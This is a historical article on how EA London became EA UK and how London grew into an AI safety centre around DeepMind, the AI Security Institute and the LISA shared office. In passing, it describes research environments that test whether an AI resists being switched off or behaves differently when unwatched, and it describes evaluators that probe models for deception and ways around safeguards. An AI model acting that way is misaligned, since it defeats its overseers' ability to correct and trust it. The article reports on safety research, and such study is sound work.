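# EA London, EA UK and the AI safety community in London

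## How EA London learned to connect people, 2012 to 2022

Effective Altruism London (EA London) was a volunteer group and later a small charity for Londoners interested in effective altruism. It ran socials, talks and workshops, sent a monthly newsletter and introduced people to one another. Since 2022 it has operated as Effective Altruism UK (EA UK). AI safety (research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems) was one of several causes that interested its members, but it rarely appears in the group's own papers from these first ten years.

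Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Slate Star Codex's *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017) gives a similar definition that stresses finding the "highest-impact ways" to help. The name was barely older than the London group. According to the *Timeline of effective altruism*, people came up with it while looking for a name for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), now the movement's central organisation, and nobody had planned for the whole movement to adopt it. When Effective Altruism London (2017) described the movement to possible donors, it emphasised members' willingness to switch causes and careers, saying they care about "doing the most good first, and particular causes and careers second".

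That willingness to switch led effective altruists to take up AI safety. They commonly compare problems by their scale, by how few people already work on them and by how much extra effort would achieve. People who take the risk from advanced AI seriously think the problem is large and that few people work on it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argues that a system's intelligence has no necessary link to its goals, so a machine far more capable than people might pursue ends that harm them. It is harder to judge how much anyone can do about this in advance. By October 2017 the movement's EA Newsletter was pointing readers to a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of AI as an issue to work on, and to an essay by Lukas Gloor on AI as a priority for reducing long-term suffering.

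### Founding and first staff

Sam Hilton, a civil servant, started EA London as a volunteer project. Accounts differ on when it began. The EA Forum's *Effective Altruism UK (formerly EA London)* page dates the launch to March 2012, but the Forum's edit history shows that an editor changed this from "early 2012". Hilton's *Lessons from a full-time community builder. Part 1 of 4. Impact assessment* (2017) puts the first social in April 2013, and a funding plan that Hilton co-signed in the month it was published also dates the group's start to four years earlier. Both dates could be right if Hilton began organising a year before holding an event. However, the early group is usually described as holding monthly socials and occasional talks, so without events it would have had little to do in 2012.

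In 2015, EA London had few institutions to introduce people to. *EA Landscape in the UK* (DavidNash and lynn, 2022) lists London's EA-related organisations that year as Founders Pledge, which works with entrepreneurs who promise to donate, and some charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommended.

In June 2016 members of the London community paid Hilton to organise full time for a year, as an experiment. The group registered as a charity that December, according to the Charity Commission's *Effective Altruism UK* entry. When Hilton went back to the civil service in late 2017, David Nash, who had volunteered with the group for three years, and Holly Morgan, who had helped to found it, took over part time. The Centre for Effective Altruism's records show that it awarded its first Community Building Grants in 2018. In 2019 it funded Nash to work full time, and Morgan left to study.

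### What a year of events achieved

The best evidence about EA London's early work comes from the review of Hilton's funded year, June 2016 to June 2017. The group spent £19,510, nearly all of it on a low wage for Hilton. It ran about 70 events with some 900 different attendees, of whom 240 came more than once. Hilton attributed 18 large changes in behaviour to the group. Twelve were pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise a tenth of their income to effective charities. Another 174 people made smaller changes to what they did or believed.

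Those figures count everything that happened around EA London, including what volunteers would have managed without a paid organiser. To estimate the counterfactual impact, the difference an activity made compared with what would have happened without it, Hilton used the number and size of events that volunteers had run in earlier years. Hilton estimated that volunteers alone would have had a third of the effect, which leaves 12 large changes, eight of them pledges, attributable to the funding. This estimate is rough and has no comparison group. Hilton put the cost at about $2,000 for each pledge or equivalent, roughly double an admittedly uncertain figure for other EA organisations that recruit and advise people, and drew no firm conclusion about whether large cities should have paid organisers. Hilton was more confident about outreach to particular groups, such as civil servants or start-up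 founders.

Before the year began, the organisers forecast between 30 and 85 large changes beyond what volunteers would achieve. The result was 12, although their forecasts for attendance and new contacts were good. The forecast of large changes was too high because it relied on surveys in which people had written that EA London's events had already changed their behaviour drastically, some choosing eight out of eight. When Hilton questioned them, they could not give clear evidence of any change. The stricter count left out some real effects, since it excluded career changes that people were still planning. But the unsupported survey answers are a strong reason to be careful with anything that attendees reported about themselves, including the later praise for introductions.

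Hilton's records of who came back are less prone to that problem because they are based on attendance. They cover August 2016 to July 2017 and count how many people attended another EA London event within 50 days of their first.

| Type of event | Events | First-time attendees | Back within 50 days | Share returning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Socials | 23 | 263 | 48 | 18% |
| Workshops | 14 | 156 | 19 | 12% |
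| Career networking | 10 | 106 | 8 | 8% |
| Talks | 16 | 221 | 15 | 7% |
| Other | 11 | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| All | 74 | 769 | 101 | 13% |

Excluding the small "other" group, newcomers to socials were the most likely to return, and more than twice as likely as newcomers to talks or career networking evenings. Attendance records had gaps, so the true return rates are probably higher for every type of event. If the aim was to build a group of regulars, it would have made sense to hold more socials and fewer talks.

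The table doesn't show whom people met, though. It counts a person as a loss if they found a future employer at a career evening and never needed to come again, and as a success if they came back for the company but met nobody useful. The audiences may also have differed from the start, with people at socials looking for friends and people at career events looking for one good contact. Hilton gives two cases that a return rate would miss: an attendee who used contacts from EA London events to help set up a parliamentary group on future generations, and a climate scientist whom the organisers introduced to a wealthy entrepreneur looking for a new project. Hilton's timesheet shows that little of the year went directly into making such connections. Events and publicity took 22% each, while one-to-one support, Facebook groups and interns together took 1%.

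### From attendance to introductions

The plan for 2018, dated 28 October 2017, was the first step away from focusing on the number of people involved. Hilton, Morgan and Nash had noticed that much of their work to bring about career changes and new projects was "facilitating networking". They had put teachers who wanted to leave the profession in touch with one another, and told people about jobs. They now planned to help people who already knew about EA start "high-impact careers and groups", and to spend less effort on recruiting newcomers. Twenty-six members had discussed a draft at an open meeting that September. The budget was £32,945 for two part-time staff.

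Nash's main target was still a form of attendance, the number of repeat visits to "focused" events, with an estimate of 390 for the year. But the target also counted one-to-ones and gave EA London credit for sending someone to another group's meeting. A one-to-one here is a private conversation in which an organiser advises someone and often introduces them to others. (Organisers also use the word for a conversation between two attendees they have paired up.) In its plan, EA London told donors that local groups seldom have enough evidence to justify much money, and that a few hours of volunteering a week might capture most of the value. An introduction is several steps removed from its eventual benefit, and EA London acknowledged that each extra step makes the benefit less certain.

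In 2018, four organisers ran a weekend in London for 30 people already familiar with EA, which provided some evidence that one-to-ones were useful. *A lesson from an EA weekend in London* (saulius, 2018) reports that the organisers paired people who did not know each other well but had something in common, gave them a list of optional questions and left them to talk for half an hour. Participants rated these conversations the most useful part of the weekend, at 7.3 out of 10 after adjustment, ahead of a careers session at 6.6 and a discussion about diversity at 4.4.

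The scores are less reliable than they look. Just before people filled in the form, saulius attached sums of money to points on the scale, so that a 10 meant £100,000 of value. Some respondents followed this and others ignored it, so saulius rescaled everyone's answers to compensate. One-to-ones also came first in the raw scores, so their ranking did not depend on the rescaling. But respondents were still guessing at the value of a conversation they had just enjoyed, much as Hilton's survey respondents had done. The write-up does not name a host organisation, but references to "David" and "Holly" in the feedback suggest that EA London's staff were there.

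By March 2019 Nash had a fuller argument against attendance as a goal, which he set out in *EA London Community Building Lessons Learnt* (DavidNash, 2019). He pointed out that events compete with family, friends and Netflix, and that the people best placed to help others are likely to be busy at work. A group that plans for turnout will tend to miss them. He thought a community depended more on its members having many links with each other than on each having a link to the organiser. He also took EA London off Meetup.com, a website for finding local events, because most people there seemed to want a hobby or new friends.

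The strategy for 2019 made this official. The aim was to "coordinate and support people in London interested in effective altruism", and Effective Altruism London (2019) set out a short theory of change, that is, an account of how the work should lead to the result:

1. EA London connects interested people to other people, ideas and resources.
2. They become more likely to find and choose careers or donations that do more good.
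3. More good gets done.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Nash supported with a handful of cases. Nash mentioned people who had heard of jobs through the network or had taken advice on entering software, finance and research, but did not say how many.

The strategy also explains why he gave up on large socials. Some in 2017 had drawn more than 70 people, many of them new and with little interest in altruism, effectiveness or both. Long-standing members and keen newcomers found it harder to have conversations they valued, and were less likely to return. Each extra person adds possible introductions, but if the newcomers care less about the subject, each conversation is less likely to be worth having, and busy people have the least patience for that.

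Socials had the best return rate in the table, but those socials averaged about 26 people. The largest monthly social Hilton had recorded by early autumn 2017 drew 66, so the crowds of 70 or more probably came later. The return rates are therefore little evidence for or against Nash's account, which is plausible but rests on his own observation. Small monthly socials continued.

The strategy also listed activities that EA London would reduce or stop, including stalls at fairs, pledge drives, skills workshops, larger public events and retreats. One reader on the forum objected that people want to improve themselves and that training attracts them. Nash replied that people with experience in a field teach it better, and that the main benefit of a workshop was usually meeting the other people there.

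The remaining tools took fairly few resources to run. Nash held one-to-ones, mostly about careers, and kept a public directory so that members could contact each other without going through him. The newsletter carried news of jobs, research and events to people who never attended anything. He also supported the sub-communities, mostly volunteer-run groups built around a cause, profession or university. *Effective Altruism London Landscape* (DavidNash and lynn, 2019) put the mailing list at 2,200, with about half opening each issue, and the directory at more than 150 people. It listed 460 members in the technology group, 690 in the animal welfare group and 50 in the biosecurity group, though most groups met only occasionally. Nash guessed that fewer than a tenth of Londoners who had heard of effective altruism, and perhaps half of those who were highly engaged, had anything to do with EA London.

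### Traces of AI safety

None of this was specific to AI safety, and there is little direct evidence that EA London brought AI safety people together in these years.

One participant in a retreat in the Mendip Hills in late summer 2017 later described talking to a stranger on a walk across the fields. The stranger was a researcher at Google DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, who was thinking about how to ensure that a powerful AI system does what people want and expected AI to match human abilities soon. The participant did not really believe this but, after many more such conversations, was listening to *Superintelligence* while cycling in Richmond Park the following summer. The participant wrote this account later and admits to having an unreliable memory. Still, it illustrates the mechanism Nash came to rely on, in which a chance meeting influences what someone does a year later. This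 was probably the same retreat at which Hilton counted 33 people, nine of whom changed their minds about which cause was most important. Hilton does not record which causes they moved to.

A few weeks later, the 2018 plan included supporting "the new Far Future group in London". Effective altruists used "far future" for work on humanity's long-term prospects, which normally included risks from AI and other threats to survival. It is unclear who ran the group, how often it met or whether AI was its main subject, and the 2019 strategy does not list it among the groups that EA London helped.

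Three comments in the feedback from the 2018 weekend were about AI. One person named "meeting AI Safety people" among the most valuable parts, another resolved to consider AI more carefully, and a third wanted more discussion of what should be done about it. There is no record of what came of those meetings. Strangers spent a day or more together at both this weekend and the Mendips retreat, and retreats were one of the formats set aside in the 2019 strategy.

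The newsletter also shared AI material. Its research round-up for October 2018 listed nearly fifty items, four of them chiefly about AI: a new newsletter on European AI policy, notes on *Superintelligence*, an interview with the researcher Paul Christiano and a research agenda for AI governance. These items publicised other people's work and were useful to a reader looking for a way into the field. The newsletter covered clean meat and global poverty in much the same way.

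*Effective Altruism London Landscape*, first posted in 2019, was edited later, and the surviving copies differ. The fuller copy lists Conjecture and DeepMind under "AI Alignment", the part of AI safety concerned with making systems do what people intend. A second copy lists only DeepMind there and lacks the medicine group. Entries that were links seem to have dropped out in copying, since the student heading is empty in both. Conjecture, an AI safety company, dates from 2022, so somebody added it more than two years after the post first appeared. We therefore can't use the list to tell what London's AI safety scene looked like in 2019. The membership figures may be later than 2019 too.

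Neither copy shows an AI safety group, but this is weak evidence because whole lists are missing. The seven new groups that EA London supported in 2016–17 were for two universities, animal welfare, finance, policy (two of them) and Quakers, and the 2019 strategy names no AI group either. Biosecurity, by contrast, did have a group. According to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism London Biosecurity Discussion Group* page, beginners and established professionals met every month or two to discuss a paper and share contacts and opportunities. A similar AI safety group may have existed, but EA London's papers from these years do not describe one. As for the AI organisations, DavidNash and lynn remark that London's EA-related employers in general "rarely have public events", which limited their contact with the wider community.

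### The change of name in 2022

Lynn Tan joined Nash as co-director in 2022, and that August the website and newsletter took the name EA UK. The organisation's income had risen from about £53,000 in the year to March 2021 to £114,000 in the following year. The charity had already registered as Effective Altruism UK in 2016, and the Charity Commission lists "Effective Altruism London" as its working name.

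Nash's reasons for the change were geographic and did not involve AI safety. Only London, Oxford and Cambridge had paid organisers, and about 14% of the UK's population lived in them. One-to-ones, the directory, the newsletter and advice on projects all worked at a distance, but people elsewhere might not think to ask a London group for help. A national body could also keep people involved after they moved, and help those in the same town to find each other and start something. He did not want EA UK to manage other local groups or take over supporting student societies, which CEA and others already did. He expected most things in London to stay the same, though he accepted that Londoners might get less attention.

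## Google DeepMind, the government institute and London's growth as an AI safety centre

London's AI safety community grew mainly around employers, starting with DeepMind. The British government started hiring safety researchers in 2023, and the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices in the city at about the same time.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, two years before the earliest date anyone gives for EA London. Hassabis sold the company to Google in 2014 for £400m, according to the New Statesman (2026), but it stayed in London. By 2017 it had researchers working on safety, including the one at the Mendips retreat that summer. In November 2017 a DeepMind team published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple computer environments for testing whether a learning program would, for example, resist being switched off or behave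 differently when nobody was watching. For years DeepMind was the obvious place for Londoners to apply for paid work in AI safety.

### The taskforce, Bletchley and AISI

The government became involved in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* dates the government's taskforce on the most advanced AI models to 24 April and puts the initial investment at more than £100m. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street, as Perrigo recounts in *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025). Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI threatened humanity's survival.

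In June ministers chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce, which they modelled on the group that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised the chair delegated authority to make decisions quickly. According to the Centre for Future Generations, within 81 days of announcing its leadership the taskforce had published a progress report, recruited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as an adviser and hired staff with over 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies.

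The taskforce also prepared the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, outside London, in November 2023. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill counted the attendance of the US vice president and the president of the European Commission among its successes, but doubted that voters would notice. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) called it a "major diplomatic breakthrough" that had not come close to solving every policy problem. Both wrote within days of the event. The more lasting result for London was a permanent employer, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the taskforce became that month.

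In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress crime and threats to the state, but work on keeping AI under human control continued. The first fund to open under the new name had £5m and offered grants of up to £200,000. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* quotes Hogarth listing human oversight of autonomous systems among the fund's subjects. The institute's website still lists alignment, control and autonomy as research areas, alongside cyber attacks and other misuse.

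The same page gives a budget of £66m a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5bn of public computing power. The page is partly out of date, because it names an interim director, whereas de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the directors that November. The staff figure is still current, since AISI's parent department reported over 100 technical staff in July 2026 and Narayan (2026), the AI minister, repeated the figure in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The budget will probably grow soon. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises AISI an extra £120m over an unspecified number of years. Even at £66m, AISI's annual budget is nearly 600 times the £114,000 that EA London took in the year to March 2022.

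AISI also pays for research elsewhere. Its largest fund, the Alignment Project, began in 2025 and offers up to £1m to each research team. In its first round it awarded over £27m to more than 60 projects, according to The Alignment Project. The fund is global, so only some of this money could have gone to London.

### How AISI works with companies and evaluators

AISI's main work is to test AI systems before their developers release them. The developer gives AISI access to a model, AISI's staff look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, and the developer can fix what they find. DSIT (2026), the parent department's annual report, says that AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models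 before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has announced a new memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind, expanding an earlier collaboration. Staff also move between the two organisations. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and the University of Oxford.

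The network also includes independent evaluators, which test AI systems for others. One of them, Apollo Research, rented space at LISA, the shared AI safety office that opened in London in September 2023. LISA's founders described Apollo as a partner of AISI. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). Researchers who learn Inspect at one London organisation can therefore use it at another.

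AISI relies on the companies' goodwill for access to their models, because it has no legal power to demand it. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but the episode showed that a decision in Washington can stop the most distinctive part of London's safety work.

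The companies that AISI tests also help pay for research it commissions. OpenAI gave £5.6m to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and The Alignment Project lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among its other backers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200m in credits for using their models, and the laboratory will have a partnership with Google DeepMind. AISI cannot do its main job without the consent of the companies it tests, though none of this proves that it goes easy on any of them.

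### The case for London

LISA's founders, including Fox and Brozowski, argued that a safety research centre belonged in London. Their main points were that the big AI companies had offices there, the city had plenty of unused talent, government was close by, and visas were easier to get than in the US. They were asking for members and money when they wrote, so they had reason to make the city look good.

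They called London the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area with offices from all the major AI companies, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All four are still there, and two are growing quickly. Anthropic opened its first London office in 2023, according to *Anthropic Plots Major London Expansion*, and is moving to one with room for 800 people. OpenAI plans to open a 544-seat office in King's Cross in 2027 and wants London to be its largest research hub outside the US, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. Eastern Eye reported that each company had around 200 London staff when it announced its move, so the two new offices will have room for more than three times their combined staff at the time.

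They are part of a wider expansion by AI firms in London. These firms signed for 565,000 square feet of offices there in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups* (2026).

It is unclear how much of this is safety work. OpenAI's London staff include people in sales and customer support, and neither company has said how many of the new desks are for safety researchers. Quinn reports that Anthropic's regional head named British institutions' understanding of AI safety as one reason for expanding there, although a company announcing a new office has an incentive to praise its hosts.

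Fox and colleagues combined two separate problems when they discussed talent. Some able people in London wanted to work on AI safety but would not or could not move to California because of visas, partners or family. Others had already trained but struggled to find work because there were so few jobs. Larger company offices and a bigger AISI help with the first problem, and with the second to the extent that they hire for safety. They also create more competition for staff. The Next Web describes American companies squeezing local start-ups, and small safety groups probably face the same pressure. AISI pays less than private companies. London still has many engineers, but the founders' description of them as "underutilised" may no longer be accurate.

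AI safety researchers in London are close to government. The founders reckoned that policymakers and researchers were all within 30 minutes of one another, and the minister for AI now attends cabinet. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised a London post, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, as having "direct lines to No. 10". This closeness helps researchers brief officials, but it is less useful for constraining AI companies, because British officials cannot yet compel them to hand over a model for testing.

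The visa argument has the least evidence. Fox and colleagues relied on the fact that MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, regularly brought groups to London partly because immigration was easier than in the US. This shows that one organisation found it easier at the time, but Fox and colleagues did not compare the two countries' rules. Immigration rules change often, and anyone deciding where to work in 2026 would need to check the current ones.

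### What effective altruism contributed, and its critics

Effective altruists had been recommending careers in AI safety since well before 2023, and some of the people who took the advice were able to help when the British government became interested. It is hard to say how many, and much of the evidence that they had any influence comes from people who objected to it.

The criticism began before the taskforce existed. On 7 April, Tiratelli (2023) attacked the movement's political influence in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*. This was five months after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had been one of the movement's biggest funders. That September, the journalist Laurie Clarke had a Politico article headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans" (*Archives for Laurie Clarke*). "Doomers" is a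 hostile name for people who think AI could cause a catastrophe.

The most direct attack on the taskforce was The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023), a report by a campaigning journalism group published just before the Bletchley summit. It found the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" with technology companies and government, and counted "several adherents" of effective altruism among its members. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) carried the same investigation, so the two should count as one source.

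The Citizens made two charges that are better judged separately. A financial interest in an AI company is an ordinary conflict of interest. Belief in effective altruism is an opinion about which problems matter most, and it becomes a problem for government if officials hear from nobody who disagrees. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, which cites Clarke's article, explains what critics feared would follow, arguing that talk of existential risk has often drawn attention away from the harm AI companies already cause and from enforcing existing laws that apply to them.

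When he took the job, before these attacks appeared, Hogarth said that AI safety was "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". If he was right, a government that wanted specialists in 2023 had few to choose from, and many of them were likely to be effective altruists or to know some. This is a reasonable defence of the hiring, but it doesn't answer the charge about company interests or show that ministers gave enough weight to other harms.

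Later events have supported the worry about companies more than the worry about effective altruism. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) shows that Sunak sought clearance to become a paid adviser to Anthropic. In September 2026 the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who was joining Anthropic in a lobbying role while still chairing a public research agency. The letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), describes this as a "clear conflict of interest". Effective altruists may have influenced how AISI began, but its survival no longer depends on Sunak or the advisers of 2023, since a Labour government has kept it and is giving it more money.

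These disputes were about wealthy donors, government advisers and the movement's ideas, not EA London or EA UK. There is no evidence that the charity contributed to the growth of DeepMind or AISI. Someone may have found a job at one of them through the charity's newsletter or a one-to-one meeting, but nobody has documented a case.

LISA's founders do not mention the charity either. After listing London's advantages, they wrote that "little community infrastructure investment has been made" there. EA London had been active for about a decade by then, but it had never tried to provide the desks, mentors and legal help that the founders said full-time researchers lacked.

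## LISA and other meeting places for AI safety, 2023 to 2025

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023, is a shared office in east London for people who work on AI safety or are training to do so. It has a small staff and offers meals and talks. Its founders thought London lacked such a place, and expected that researchers who worked and ate together would criticise each other's ideas, start joint projects and hire one another. EA London had wanted similar results from its socials and one-to-ones, but it spread a much smaller budget across every cause its members cared about. Before the pandemic, Londoners interested in effective altruism worked side by side only two to four times a month, according to DavidNash and lynn.

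### Founders, members and tenants

Six people founded LISA, including James Fox, Mike Brozowski and Ryan Kidd. Kidd helps to run MATS, the mentoring programme for new researchers, according to Somo's *LISA Presents*. The company behind the office dates from June 2023 and first had an address on Commercial Road in Whitechapel, according to Endole's *Safe Ai London Ltd*. LISA later moved to Holywell Row, near Old Street, which Fox and colleagues thought convenient for policy people and the technology offices at King's Cross. Fox, Brozowski and another founder, Christian Smith, left the board in July 2024. LISA registered as a charity in January 2025, and the Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* entry lists five trustees, including Kidd and Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI.

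Residents get a desk they can use at any hour, meals, meeting rooms and help with immigration and accommodation. Affiliate members can only come to talks, workshops and other events. Short visits are free, while long-term residents pay rates that depend on their circumstances. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues invited researchers who could not afford these rates to get in touch anyway.

Selection is therefore a bigger barrier than money. Residents normally need a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference, and LISA also considers whether they suit its mission and culture. An advisory board helps to decide who is admitted, and its first members came from organisations and programmes already in the office. They know the field well enough to judge applicants, but this also gives existing tenants a say over who joins them, which could narrow the range of views. The founders acknowledged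 the danger of groupthink. They said they would support many lines of research and expected some to fail.

The first tenants and programmes were:

- **Apollo Research**, which tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour, especially deception.
- **BlueDot Impact**, which teaches courses on AI safety and had more than 2,000 graduates within months of LISA's opening.
- **MATS**, whose extension lets some participants continue their projects after the main programme.
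- **ARENA**, which Fox describes as a four-to-five-week course in the engineering skills needed for technical AI safety work.
- **Leap Labs**, a start-up that studies how AI models work internally.

By early 2025, when LISA advertised for a chief executive, it also housed several newer programmes and individual researchers affiliated with more than 50 other organisations and universities. It had five full-time staff.

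### The gap between training and a research post

The founders described the route into AI safety as a series of phases, from motivated beginner to researcher doing important work. They thought people were most likely to get stuck between training and a research post. Someone who had finished MATS or a relevant doctorate might have the skills but find very few jobs. Such a person could work alone on a grant, but Fox and colleagues considered lone researchers less productive. Another option was to start an organisation, which required co-founders, early staff and a legal structure that could receive grants.

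LISA offered these people a desk and colleagues. It also planned to offer fiscal sponsorship, in which an established organisation receives and administers money for a new one, so that researchers could start work before setting up a charity or company.

How much an office can help depends on why people are stuck. If good candidates and employers don't know about each other, or would-be founders have nobody to start an organisation with, putting them in the same building should help. If there is too little money for salaries, introductions will mostly affect which candidate gets each job. LISA can increase the number of jobs only by helping organisations start or grow, so its support for small organisations matters more to its argument than its help for individual job seekers.

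Training places were also competitive. Nearly 400 people applied for the ARENA course that ran in January and February 2024, far more than a short course in a shared office could take. AISI and the AI companies have expanded in London since LISA opened, which has changed the supply of jobs. The gap the founders described was probably real in 2023, but nobody appears to have measured whether it is still the main bottleneck.

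### How the office is meant to produce collaborations

Many useful exchanges are too small to justify arranging a meeting. A researcher might need help installing software, or ten minutes with someone who will look for flaws in a new idea. The founders gave both as examples of help that is hard to find in an ordinary office. In a shared office, a researcher can ask at the next desk or over lunch. After some months, people know who is knowledgeable and easy to work with, which is most of what they need to know before proposing a joint project or offering a job.

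LISA also holds events for people who would not otherwise talk to each other. It offers lunchtime talks, a weekly breakfast club and groups that discuss recent papers to visiting programmes. It says it also encourages collaboration through hackathons, where small teams work on a problem for a day or two.

At EA London, David Nash introduced people he knew and guessed would be useful to each other, so his memory limited how many introductions he could make. At LISA, residents find useful contacts themselves. LISA selects its residents, which keeps out the uninterested newcomers who had put Nash off large socials, but most beginners can't get a desk there.

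LISA's evening event *How can I make AI go well?* gave priority to professionals who did not yet work in AI safety and matched them for short conversations based on what they had written about themselves. This was similar to EA London's older method. LISA's dinner *Dine & Align* brought 30 fellows from two Cambridge programmes to meet others in the British AI safety field, and 61 people attended. In May 2026 the *Saturday AI Safety Studio* began holding working sessions at LISA's office for people exploring a career in the field. It limited each group to 15 people and held 15-minute interviews with shortlisted applicants beforehand.

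The office is also useful for policy work. In response to LISA's announcement on the EA Forum, one commenter complained of having to visit four or five places in London in a day for meetings and hoped to hold them all in one place. Fox and colleagues replied that residents could bring visitors and that LISA had no fixed quota for technical and non-technical members. BlueDot reported that a civil servant it was working with regularly used its office at LISA and could talk to researchers directly.

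### Funding and the move to King's Cross

LISA's largest known funder is Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a San Francisco grantmaker that has supported much of the effective altruism movement. It gave LISA $237,000 for general support in 2023. Another grant, whose date is unclear, provided £640,000 over two years for the shared office. Open Philanthropy added £563,600 for general support in 2024, and its largest grant, £1,268,000, followed in March 2025, according to its *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025). The four grants total about $3.4m. The March 2025 grant was 11 times EA UK's income in the year to March 2022.

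LISA depended heavily on this money. In June 2024 it had net assets of £303,000 but only about £26,000 in the bank, according to Endole. When it advertised for a chief executive in early 2025, the duties included finding more donors.

La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026) reported in December that LISA had agreed to rent a much larger office, covering 82,000 square feet on six floors of a new building, and would move in during 2027. LISA's chief executive, Krzysztof Bar, said it had "already outgrown its current space" and wanted room for organisations "that do not exist yet".

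LISA will have room for 400 to 500 people if it uses its space about as densely as OpenAI and Anthropic plan to use their new offices nearby. It is unclear who will pay for the space, and no Open Philanthropy grant to LISA after March 2025 is publicly known. If the founders were right about how the office works, a bigger one should produce more collaborations, but only if LISA can fill it without lowering its admission standards. It will also be harder for everyone to know everyone else.

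### Evidence that introductions led to work

The most specific evidence comes from testimonials that LISA published in its first months. Henry Sleight of MATS wrote that one participant in MATS's fourth extension had taken a job with an organisation based at LISA, and that several others had started research projects with LISA members they had not, as far as Sleight knew, worked closely with before. Jessica Rumbelow hired Leap Labs' first full-time researcher, an ARENA graduate, after meeting them in the office. BlueDot found extra teachers there at the last minute for workshops with the British government.

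Other testimonials describe help with research. Joseph Miller, an engineer at FAR AI, told LISA about meeting Arthur Conmy at its office and asking about a paper by Conmy that Miller was studying for follow-up work. Miller also talked with another researcher, Hoagy Cunningham, about autoencoders, a tool for finding concepts inside an AI model. Miller could have emailed instead, but questions about someone's methods are often easier to ask and answer in person.

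These accounts are better evidence than the survey scores that misled EA London's organisers in 2016, because they describe specific events that can be checked. But LISA chose which ones to publish, and it had no reason to include researchers who made no useful contacts there. Four of the five people who wrote on behalf of tenants and programmes sat on LISA's advisory board. Gleave, who praised LISA after visiting for several days, already headed Miller's organisation and later became a trustee.

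It is also hard to know what would have happened without LISA. Sleight wrote that the MATS extension "would not have been possible without LISA", but MATS might have rented an ordinary office, where its participants would have met fewer people from other organisations. Leap Labs would presumably have hired a researcher eventually. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind credited LISA with hosting Conmy and Callum McDougall while they worked on a paper about copy suppression, a mechanism inside language models. The paper is a concrete result, but Nanda also mentored the two researchers, which probably mattered more to the paper than where they worked.

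Fox and colleagues reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI had all hired LISA residents, but not how many. Their two-year goals were more demanding, calling for former residents to reach important posts in AI safety, including some who would otherwise have had different careers. They also promised to evaluate residents' impact regularly. Nobody appears to have published figures showing whether LISA met these goals. ARENA publishes reports on the quality of its participants and what they learn in its courses, but readers can't use them to separate the effect of the teaching from that of the building.

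The behaviour of tenants and funders is some independent evidence that LISA is useful. Apollo and BlueDot were still there in early 2025, more than a year after it opened, although long-term residents pay and could have left. This evidence is weaker because the office is subsidised, and a cheap office with free lunches is attractive even to people who never collaborate. Open Philanthropy kept renewing its support and more than doubled its general grant between 2024 and 2025. It presumably saw more of LISA's results than outsiders have, but its short public descriptions of the grants don't include any. LISA probably led to some jobs and projects that would not have happened otherwise, but there is no good basis for estimating how many.

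### Meeting places for students and newcomers

Arcadia Impact worked mostly with people at an earlier stage. It began as the London EA Hub, and under its new name it supported effective altruism groups at Imperial College, University College London, King's College London and the London School of Economics. It mentored student organisers and ran events such as retreats. The four universities together had over 114,000 students, so even a small share would be many potential recruits.

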